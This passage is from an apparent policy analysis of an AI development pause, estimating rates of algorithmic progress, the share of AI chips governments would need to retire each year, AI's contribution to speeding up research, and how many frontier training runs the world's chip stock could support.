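This equals 1 when *C* has shrunk by a factor of *g*^(1/(1 + *s*)). For a *g* of 3 and an *s* of 0.3, the factor is about 2.3, so the required retirement rate falls from 67% to 57% a year. After three years, 7.9% of the chips would remain instead of 3.7%. These figures are calculated with an illustrative exponent and are not published findings.

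The Transformer experiments imply an exponent of roughly 0.3. Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible part of a model's error is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.093 for a modern Transformer, and 0.067 for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, or as the Transformer's own compute to the power 0.39. But this describes a single design change from 2017, and the algorithms researchers find during a pause could have quite different exponents.

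A second correction may apply to the threefold figure itself. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute of notable models at 4.1-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.3, that growth would have raised measured efficiency 1.5-fold a year without any new ideas. If the historical threefold rate includes this effect, only about twofold would remain once runs stopped growing. If runs shrank, offsetting a twofold gain would mean retiring about 40% of chips a year. Forethought gets a similar rate of 1.9-fold a year by another calculation, though from an earlier version of the same experiments. It finds that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months with every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the growth of runs made it appear to double every seven months.

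Neither correction is safe to rely on alone. The 57% figure assumes that the largest run shrinks along with the total stock of chips. A developer that can keep its run at full size by taking chips from other work keeps the full algorithmic gain. Scale dependence also makes a broken pause more dangerous. Forethought notes that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain in a much larger run. Methods that seem minor on small clusters could therefore produce a large jump in capability as soon as someone rebuilt a large cluster.

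### Data quality and reinforcement learning

Gains from better data may instead shrink as training runs grow. Patel and Han, whose experiments credited data with more of the gains than model recipes, suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most. A small model has little room for poor material, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering training text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it. If this pattern holds, smaller runs would get more out of better data, and governments would have to retire more chips. An *s* of −0.1 and a *g* of 3 would raise the required rate from 67% to about 70%.

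It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Epoch AI reports that capabilities kept improving in the year before its review even though training compute grew little, and it considers better data the more likely reason. That kind of progress would continue during a pause with fixed compute.

Patel and Han also give one of the few 2026 estimates. They found that going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Offsetting this would require retiring 36% of chips annually. They give several reasons why their figure is below the usual threefold estimate. Their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, their test used fairly easy questions, and they left out text written by AI systems or paid experts. Their figure is best read as a low estimate that covers only public data and pretraining.

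*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also casts doubt on fast rates. It estimates that core algorithms other than the Transformer have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The paper's rough guess is that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the remaining 100-fold saving amounts to 1.9-fold a year.

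None of these low figures includes reinforcement learning, which is becoming more important. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as if training compute had increased about tenfold. That was a single step, and too few companies publish what they spend on this stage to calculate a yearly rate. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year for this stage, without explaining its source. Multiplied by threefold for pretraining, that would make *g* about 9.

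Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model learns this way by trying tasks and receiving a reward for success, so it learns little until it sometimes succeeds. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because better data had made them good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought thinks the gains are probably larger for larger models, but finds no conclusive evidence. Models that exist when a pause begins already succeed often enough to learn this way, so developers could keep training them on new tasks without another large pretraining run.

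In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho, who worked on both the threefold and sixfold estimates, says the guess might change from one day to the next.

### Choosing a figure

The table lists the main estimates and, for each, the share of a fixed stock of chips that governments would have to retire each year to offset that rate of progress. The retirement rates are calculated from the published values and do not include the correction for scale.

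| Estimate | What it covers | *g* | Share retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3 | 23% |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining in small runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 36% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining without new data, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 52% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | 65% |
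| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, from 2023 | 6 (1 to 50) | 83% |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 90% |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 94% to 98% |

To limit the best model that anyone could train, governments need to estimate frontier progress, which is how much more capability a fixed amount of compute yields each year. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure. The studies with lower estimates leave out new data, reinforcement learning or both. Much of the evidence for tenfold or more comes from comparing models at the same level of capability, where distillation and inefficient early models inflate the rate. Comparing models with the same training compute comes closer to the situation in a pause. Epoch AI does this for GPT-3 and a much later OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, and gets twofold to fivefold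 a year.

A cautious government should plan for sixfold progress a year, because underestimating progress is harder to correct than overestimating it. If it retires 83% of chips a year and *g* is really 3, effective compute halves every year. The government will have destroyed more chips than necessary, but it can slow the retirements. If it plans for threefold progress and *g* is really 6, effective compute doubles every year, which may create capabilities that are impossible to take back. Until someone tests the scale correction in much larger runs, the government should treat it as a safety margin rather than a reason for a lower retirement rate.

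If the aim is to limit how many actors can match today's best models, catch-up progress is the right measure, and 20-fold a year is a more suitable figure. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is one five-hundredth of the compute that trained Grok 4. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell threefold a year, a training run at the ceiling could match it after 5.7 years. If it fell 20-fold a year, that would take just over two years. These times would be longer if some of the gains appear only in larger runs.

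To offset algorithmic progress of 20-fold a year, governments would have to retire 95% of chips each year, including those of small owners. A policy based on frontier progress would retire far fewer chips and do little to limit the access effect.

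## How a pause would change the speed of algorithmic progress

The historical estimates of *g* come from a period when AI companies were buying more chips, hiring more researchers and spending more money every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. A pause would end that growth, and retiring chips would leave researchers with fewer for testing ideas. Investors would have less reason to fund the work, and governments might ban some of it. All of this would lower *g*. But AI systems now do part of the research, and developers could keep using existing models during a pause.

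If the net effect of a pause were to lower *g* from 3 to 2, governments would have to retire half of a fixed stock of chips each year instead of two thirds.

### Labour and chips as inputs to research

Besides chips for testing ideas, researchers need labour to come up with them and write the code. Tadepalli combines the two in a model taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

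software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute means the chips used for experiments, and labour includes work by people and AI systems. Halving a developer's R&D compute slows its algorithmic progress to 73% of the original speed (0.5^0.45). Halving its labour slows progress to 68% of the original speed, and halving both slows it to 50%.

Speed here is measured on a logarithmic scale. At half speed, algorithms take two years to make the gain they used to make in one, so a *g* of 3 becomes √3, or about 1.7. By the same calculation, *g* would fall from 3 to 2.1 if investors withdrew and research labour halved as a result, and to 2.2 if researchers lost half their chips instead.

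The exponents are based on judgement, but other forecasters use similar ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and experiments about equal weight, which makes both exponents 0.5. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasting model that ten times as much compute for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research, which implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute.

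### A retirement schedule that slows itself

If retiring chips slows research in this way, governments can remove a smaller share each year.

Let *S* be the share of the original stock left after *t* years. Suppose that R&D compute shrinks in proportion to the stock and that research labour stays fixed. If *g* is 3 at the start, algorithms improve at a continuous rate of ln 3, or 1.0986 a year. As the stock shrinks, the rate falls to 1.0986 × *S*^0.45. To hold effective compute flat, governments must remove chips at the same rate:

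d*S*/d*t* = −1.0986 × *S*^0.45 × *S*

The solution is

*S* = (1 + 0.45 × 1.0986 × *t*)^(−1/0.45)

On this schedule, 41% of the chips remain after one year and 6% after five. If *g* stayed at 3, only 33% could remain after one year and 0.4% after five. The share of remaining chips that governments retire each year also falls, from 59% in the first year to 29% in the fifth. If *g* stayed at 3, they would have to retire 67% every year.

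Research slows further if AI systems do the research and run on the same chips. In the extreme case, all research labour comes from AI and shrinks in proportion to the stock. The two exponents then add up to 1, and the schedule becomes

*S* = 1 / (1 + 1.0986 × *t*)

This leaves 15% of the chips after five years. The table compares the schedules. All its figures are calculated from the model and are not published findings.

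| Years since the start | Stock left if *g* stays at 3 | Stock left if experiments slow | Stock left if experiments and AI labour both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 41% | 48% |
| 2 | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 13% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1.9% | 8% |

The exact exponent on compute makes little difference. Changing it from 0.45 to 0.4 would leave 5.5% of the chips after five years, and changing it to 0.5 would leave 7%.

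The schedule's other assumptions matter more. One is that developers lose research chips as fast as they lose other chips. But a developer that used 30% of its chips for research could lose two thirds of its stock and still run as many experiments as before by raising that share to 90%. Its research would not slow in the first year, though it would have few chips left to serve customers.

The model also counts R&D compute in physical chips, although better algorithms may reduce the compute that experiments need too. Suppose researchers test a new method by training a small model to a certain level of ability. If that training takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier, they can run the same test on a third of the chips. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in this way, holding effective compute constant would also hold the amount of research constant, and *g* would stay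 at 3. Experiments that must run at a fixed size, such as tests of how a method behaves in a large cluster, would still need as many chips as before.

The schedule for AI labour has the same problem. It assumes that the number of AI researchers falls with the number of chips, but more efficient models let each chip run more AI researchers. If that efficiency improved as fast as training efficiency, AI labour would hold steady and only 6% of the chips could remain after five years, rather than 15%.

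A government could also ignore the slowdown and keep retiring two thirds of the remaining chips every year. If the model is right, this would be far more than necessary, because algorithms would improve at most about ninefold, however long the pause lasted. After five years, effective compute would be 3% of its original level.

### Harder ideas and slower growth

Algorithmic progress would probably slow in a pause even if every chip stayed in use. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In the past, companies made up for this by adding chips and staff.

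Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of this process:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the accumulated gain in algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithmic progress continues but slows every year.

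The paper applies the model to time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend.

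Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same line in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive. The test also covers only the effect of compute on a finished model. It gives no evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which is the claim that matters most in a pause. They assume this dependence, and the main version of their model treats experiments as the only input to research. That assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips.

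An appendix adds human labour to the model. In this version, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress less, unless labour growth also slows, which is plausible according to the paper.

The labour and compute model can also account for new ideas getting harder to find. Suppose compute for experiments used to grow threefold a year and research labour twofold, while *g* stayed at 3. With Greenblatt's exponents, the added inputs should have made research 2.4 times as fast each year. Since progress did not speed up, each threefold improvement must have made the next one about 2.4 times as hard. If both inputs were then frozen, algorithms would improve 2.2-fold in the first year and about eightfold over five years, compared with 243-fold over five years at a constant *g* of 3.

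If governments also retired chips to hold effective compute flat, both effects would apply:

*S* = (1 + 1.25 × 1.0986 × *t*)^(−1/1.25)

The 1.25 is the sum of 0.45 for lost chips and 0.80 for harder ideas. Half the chips would remain after one year and 19% after five. These results depend on illustrative growth rates, but they show that using a historical *g* for a long pause could greatly overstate how many chips must be removed.

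Forecasters reached a similar view in an online discussion about halting the growth of AI hardware. One participant guessed that about half of algorithmic progress results from growing hardware. If so, halting that growth would stop the direct gains from larger training runs and about half of the algorithmic gains, slowing overall AI progress to around a quarter of its former speed.

One of the builders of the AI Futures Project's model then used it to test this case. In the model, if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that could take over coding would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. That is 12 years after the halt instead of three, which is consistent with the guess. If growth stopped in 2029, the delay would be only about a year, because developers would already have most of the compute they needed.

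The factor of four refers to all AI progress, so it should not be applied to *g*. In the same calculation, algorithmic progress averaged about half its normal speed over the first 12 years, which would reduce a *g* of 3 to 1.7. The calculation left out most of the effect of AI systems doing research and assumed that compute stopped growing but did not shrink.

### How much AI already speeds up research

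The best evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

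The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

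Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that factors other than AI probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

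Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how index scores relate to *g*, which they do not measure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If overall progress became twice as fast while training compute grew at the same rate as before, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty.

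If algorithms used to improve threefold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the annual improvement factor *g* is 3^2.5, or about 16, which is worrying for a pause. This figure is far less certain than the historical estimates because it applies to one company and is calculated from a redacted assessment.

Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because ideas have also become harder to find, Cotra thinks AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic employees informally report a multiple of about 12.

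Greenblatt was much more doubtful when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes such a gain to mean that AI help is worth as much to the company as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point.

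A pause would stop this help from growing but would not remove it, since the models already exist. Cotra argues that AI must contribute more and more to keep progress at its new speed, because faster research uses up easy ideas faster. If developers could not train more capable models, the acceleration should fade. Retiring chips would make it fade sooner, because developers could run fewer AI researchers.

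### Whether chips explain part of the acceleration

Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, since METR's 80% includes the effect of additional R&D compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but companies separately count the chips they use for experiments.

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They then have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, so the company benefits from giving them about *K* times as much R&D compute. Under Greenblatt's model, progress speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and chips for 45%. If this split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI itself and 36% from the extra chips.

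This argument rests on what a sensible company would do, not on figures for Anthropic's R&D compute, which outsiders do not have. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown quickly, but much of that may pay for training models and serving customers. The argument also assumes that each extra chip costs the company as much as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also mentions an Anthropic researcher who described being held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by writing code.

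Tadepalli and METR may partly be attributing the same gains to different causes. If AI makes extra experiments worthwhile, one can credit the results to AI or to the chips that ran the experiments. The distinction matters during a pause because governments can remove the chips and leave the AI models in place. Suppose algorithms now improve at 2.5 times their historical rate, and chips account for 45% of that gain. Without the additional R&D compute, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, so *g* would be about 6 if it was historically 3. If AI accounted for the whole gain, *g* would stay near 16 until governments removed enough chips to limit AI labour as well.

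### How little compute some ideas need

These calculations all assume that losing chips slows research smoothly and predictably. Barnett's 2025 catalogue of 36 innovations gives reason to doubt this. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of them. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

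If so, an exponent of 0.45 for compute is too high once the stock of chips has become small. With an exponent of 0.2, the schedule would leave 2.5% of the chips after five years instead of 6%. Keeping 2.5% is still keeping six times as many chips as a constant *g* would allow. But if the exponent were 0.2 and governments followed the 6% schedule, effective compute would more than double.

Barnett's count probably understates how much researchers depend on chips, though. It leaves out ideas that researchers tested and dropped, and it counts a minor adjustment the same as a major new design. Small experiments can also fail to show the value of the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the gains.

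Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it processes text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so it seemed to offer little benefit. It became an important improvement as models grew, and developers used it in models such as PaLM and Falcon. A researcher with eight chips could have invented the method but might not have recognised its value.

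Another open question is how easily labour can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's model, a developer can make up for any loss of chips with enough additional labour. After losing 90% of its R&D compute, it would need 6.6 times as much labour to keep the same pace, which is less than the tenfold help that Cotra thinks AI may already provide. If labour and experiments are complements, so that researchers can't do much with untested ideas, no amount of AI labour would make up for the lost chips. The AI Futures Project's model assumes something similar, in that additional coding labour can speed up research by a factor of 15 at most.

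*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect AI systems to improve algorithms in a loop that keeps accelerating, while others expect the acceleration to stop because new ideas become harder to find or compute runs short. Most of the evidence comes from years when labour and chips grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Companies have had little reason to test how much productive researchers slow down when they have fewer chips.

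### What a research ban could add

Governments could also restrict the research itself. The AI Futures Project describes a near-total pause in which all major nations ban AI research and computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning. It expects progress to become at least ten times slower. If progress ran at a tenth of its former speed, a *g* of 3 would fall to 1.12, and governments would need to retire only about 10% of chips a year.

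In the labour and compute model, a ban would have to eliminate 98.5% of research labour to slow progress tenfold if the chips stayed in place. Eliminating 90% would slow it only about 3.5-fold and leave *g* at 1.4. A tenfold slowdown becomes more realistic if governments also cut R&D compute by 90%.

Even a 90% cut in labour would be hard to enforce. One reviewer of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that a ban and a taboo would be enough, and expects a tenfold slowdown to require extensive, intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. People would also dispute the boundary between legal and forbidden work far more than they do with cloning, because someone who cleans a text collection or makes a program use less memory may be improving an ordinary product, a future AI model, or both.

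AI labour would weaken a ban further. If a ban left one researcher in ten at work, and AI made each of them ten times as productive, total research labour would return to its level before AI began to help. Secret groups might not get as much help, because they would need chips to run the AI systems and might not have access to the best models. Even so, we could not judge how much research had stopped by counting the researchers who had left the field.

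The reviewer adds that timing would be difficult, because AI capable enough to help governments enforce the ban might arrive too late for a slowdown to prevent the danger.

Algorithmic progress could therefore slow tenfold if a ban and deep cuts to R&D compute both succeed, but governments shouldn't count on that when they set a retirement rate. A threefold or fourfold slowdown is a more reasonable hope for a strict ban.

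### Values of *g* for a pause

The next table gives low, middle and high values. All three start from a historical *g* of 3 and assume that governments retire enough chips to hold effective compute flat, and that the number of research chips falls in proportion. Only the low and middle values allow for ideas getting harder to find. The figures are calculations from the labour and compute model, not published estimates.

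| Value | Conditions | *g* in the first year | Share of chips retired in the first year | Total algorithmic gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A ban removes 90% of research labour | 1.3 | 23% | 2.4-fold |
| Middle | Research labour stays the same | 2 | 50% | 5.2-fold |
| High | AI help makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before | 6 | 83% | 80-fold |

The middle value is the most likely for an enforced pause that limits chips but not research. It is close to the 1.7 implied by the online discussion, and it would rise to almost 3 if the historical figure were 6. The high value starts from a *g* of about 16 and falls to 6 because the first year's chip removals slow research. The low value requires a ban that works much better than anyone has shown is possible.

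Progress slows in all three cases, so governments that kept using the first-year rate would retire too many chips later. Even in the high case, the 80-fold gain over five years averages 2.4-fold a year. Governments could start by planning for sixfold progress and lower that estimate each year if new measurements of *g* supported it. They would also have to check that the retired chips included research chips. If developers kept all their research chips and gave up chips that served customers instead, *g* could stay near 16 in the first year, and effective compute would rise about 2.7-fold even after 83% of the stock was retired.

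## How many chips exist and how few a frontier training run needs

Governments that want to retire half or five sixths of the world's AI chips need to know how many there are. Nobody has counted them directly. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is based on sales.

Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total. Of the $115.3 billion Nvidia earned from data centres in the fiscal year to January 2025, $102.3 billion came from computing products. Epoch AI divides that $102.3 billion among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then uses each model's price to estimate the number sold. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

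Most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90% confidence interval of about 1.5-fold in either direction. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips, where they rest largely on indirect evidence. The total covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not smaller chip designers.

A 1.5-fold error in the stock matters less than a similar error in *g*, which compounds every year. If *g* is 3 and governments remove chips on schedule, the stock shrinks 1.5-fold in under five months, so an error of that size in the starting figure shifts the schedule by less than five months.

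The January figure is already out of date. Total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If the January figure describes the end of 2025 and growth is steady, the stock was about 24 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and will be about 39 million by the end of the year. Both totals are calculations, not published estimates, but 24 million is a reasonable working figure.

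New deliveries are growing at nearly the same pace. The 2.5-fold yearly growth that You found means the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI reports that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

A new chip model can raise the total quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, but their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI. That quarter's TPUs had computing power equal to about 13% of the January stock.

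### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of that to Google's own TPUs.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's records also list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns. An order to retire Anthropic's chips would therefore go largely to its suppliers, who could comply by taking chips away from other customers. To limit a particular developer, governments would need to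 know who uses each cluster as well as who owns it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, selects ads and posts for social media feeds, or runs AI features in search engines. Companies could move many of these chips to model training.

The stock is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If both countries retired two thirds of their chips, the United States would give up about 11.5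 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.6 million, and the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China. These figures use the mid-2026 total and leave out smuggled chips.

### Why the unit matters

Governments could set a retirement target as a percentage of chips, computing speed or electrical power. The same percentage would have a different effect in each case, because owners can choose which chips to give up.

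Two batches in Epoch AI's delivery data show how large the difference can be. In the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia delivered about 260,000 H100s, and Google received about 249,000 of a smaller chip, the TPU v5e. The TPU v5e has a fifth of the H100's speed and is rated at 225 watts, compared with 700 watts for the H100. Suppose one owner had both batches, had to retire two thirds of them, and wanted to keep as much computing power as possible. The results below are calculations from the delivery data.

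| Unit of the target | What the owner retires | Computing power left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | All the TPUs and 90,000 H100s | 55% |
| Watts | All the TPUs and 146,000 H100s | 37% |
| H100-equivalents | Any mix with two thirds of the computing power | 33% |

If *g* is 3, effective compute stays flat only under the target in H100-equivalents. It rises 10% in a year under the target in watts and 65% under the target in chips.

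Inspectors can easily measure a data centre's power use from outside the building, but it is about twice the rated power of the chips, because servers, cooling and other equipment also need electricity. An owner could therefore meet part of a power target by installing better cooling instead of retiring chips.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but some developers train with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. This makes little difference when comparing most chips, because they do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. But in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models, puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed. A Rubin chip would therefore count for 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A treaty would have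 to specify the number format, or owners would argue for whichever one suited their chips.

Peak speed is an even poorer guide to how many AI systems a chip can run. The hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, and chips that share a model also have to exchange results. Memory and networking can therefore limit speed before arithmetic does. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could thus run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

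This matters for retiring chips because AI agents now do part of the research. If owners retired their oldest chips first, a two-thirds cut in H100-equivalents would remove less than two thirds of the capacity to run agents. Governments that want to slow AI research would need a second metric that includes memory and networking. H100-equivalents remain the best available unit for limiting training runs.

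### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of the models took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN reports that the 10²⁶ figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

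The word "most" probably leaves out Anthropic's largest models. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which share an underlying model, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The disclosure would then cover smaller models and earlier Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Nesov infers this from the wording and from published loss curves, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

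Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which Kaplan says have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data.

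This gives algorithms a larger role than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, which attributed only a little more than half of yearly progress to them. The two claims cover different periods and models, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim. The company has an interest in appearing efficient. But it has less reason to understate its compute to escape regulation, because since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

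backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods found since then save a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. On these assumptions, a rival would still need tens of thousands of chips.

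### How many runs the stock could support

The formula for FLOP in a training run gives the number of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* lists the H100's total processing performance as about 15,800. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives a speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100 running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) performs

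990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 16,000 with 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. Nesov reached a similar figure with a different method, based partly on the cost of running the models, and guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute.

A stock of 24 million H100-equivalents could support about 750 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The next table repeats the calculation for larger runs. The FLOP figures for the two Anthropic models are Nesov's guesses, and the numbers of chips and runs are calculated.

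| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Runs the stock could support at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models, at most | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 750 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 250 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 150 |
| Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 480,000 | 50 |

With the published figure of 15 million H100-equivalents, the first row would be about 470 runs. If the true stock in January was only 10 million, that was still enough for more than 300 runs.

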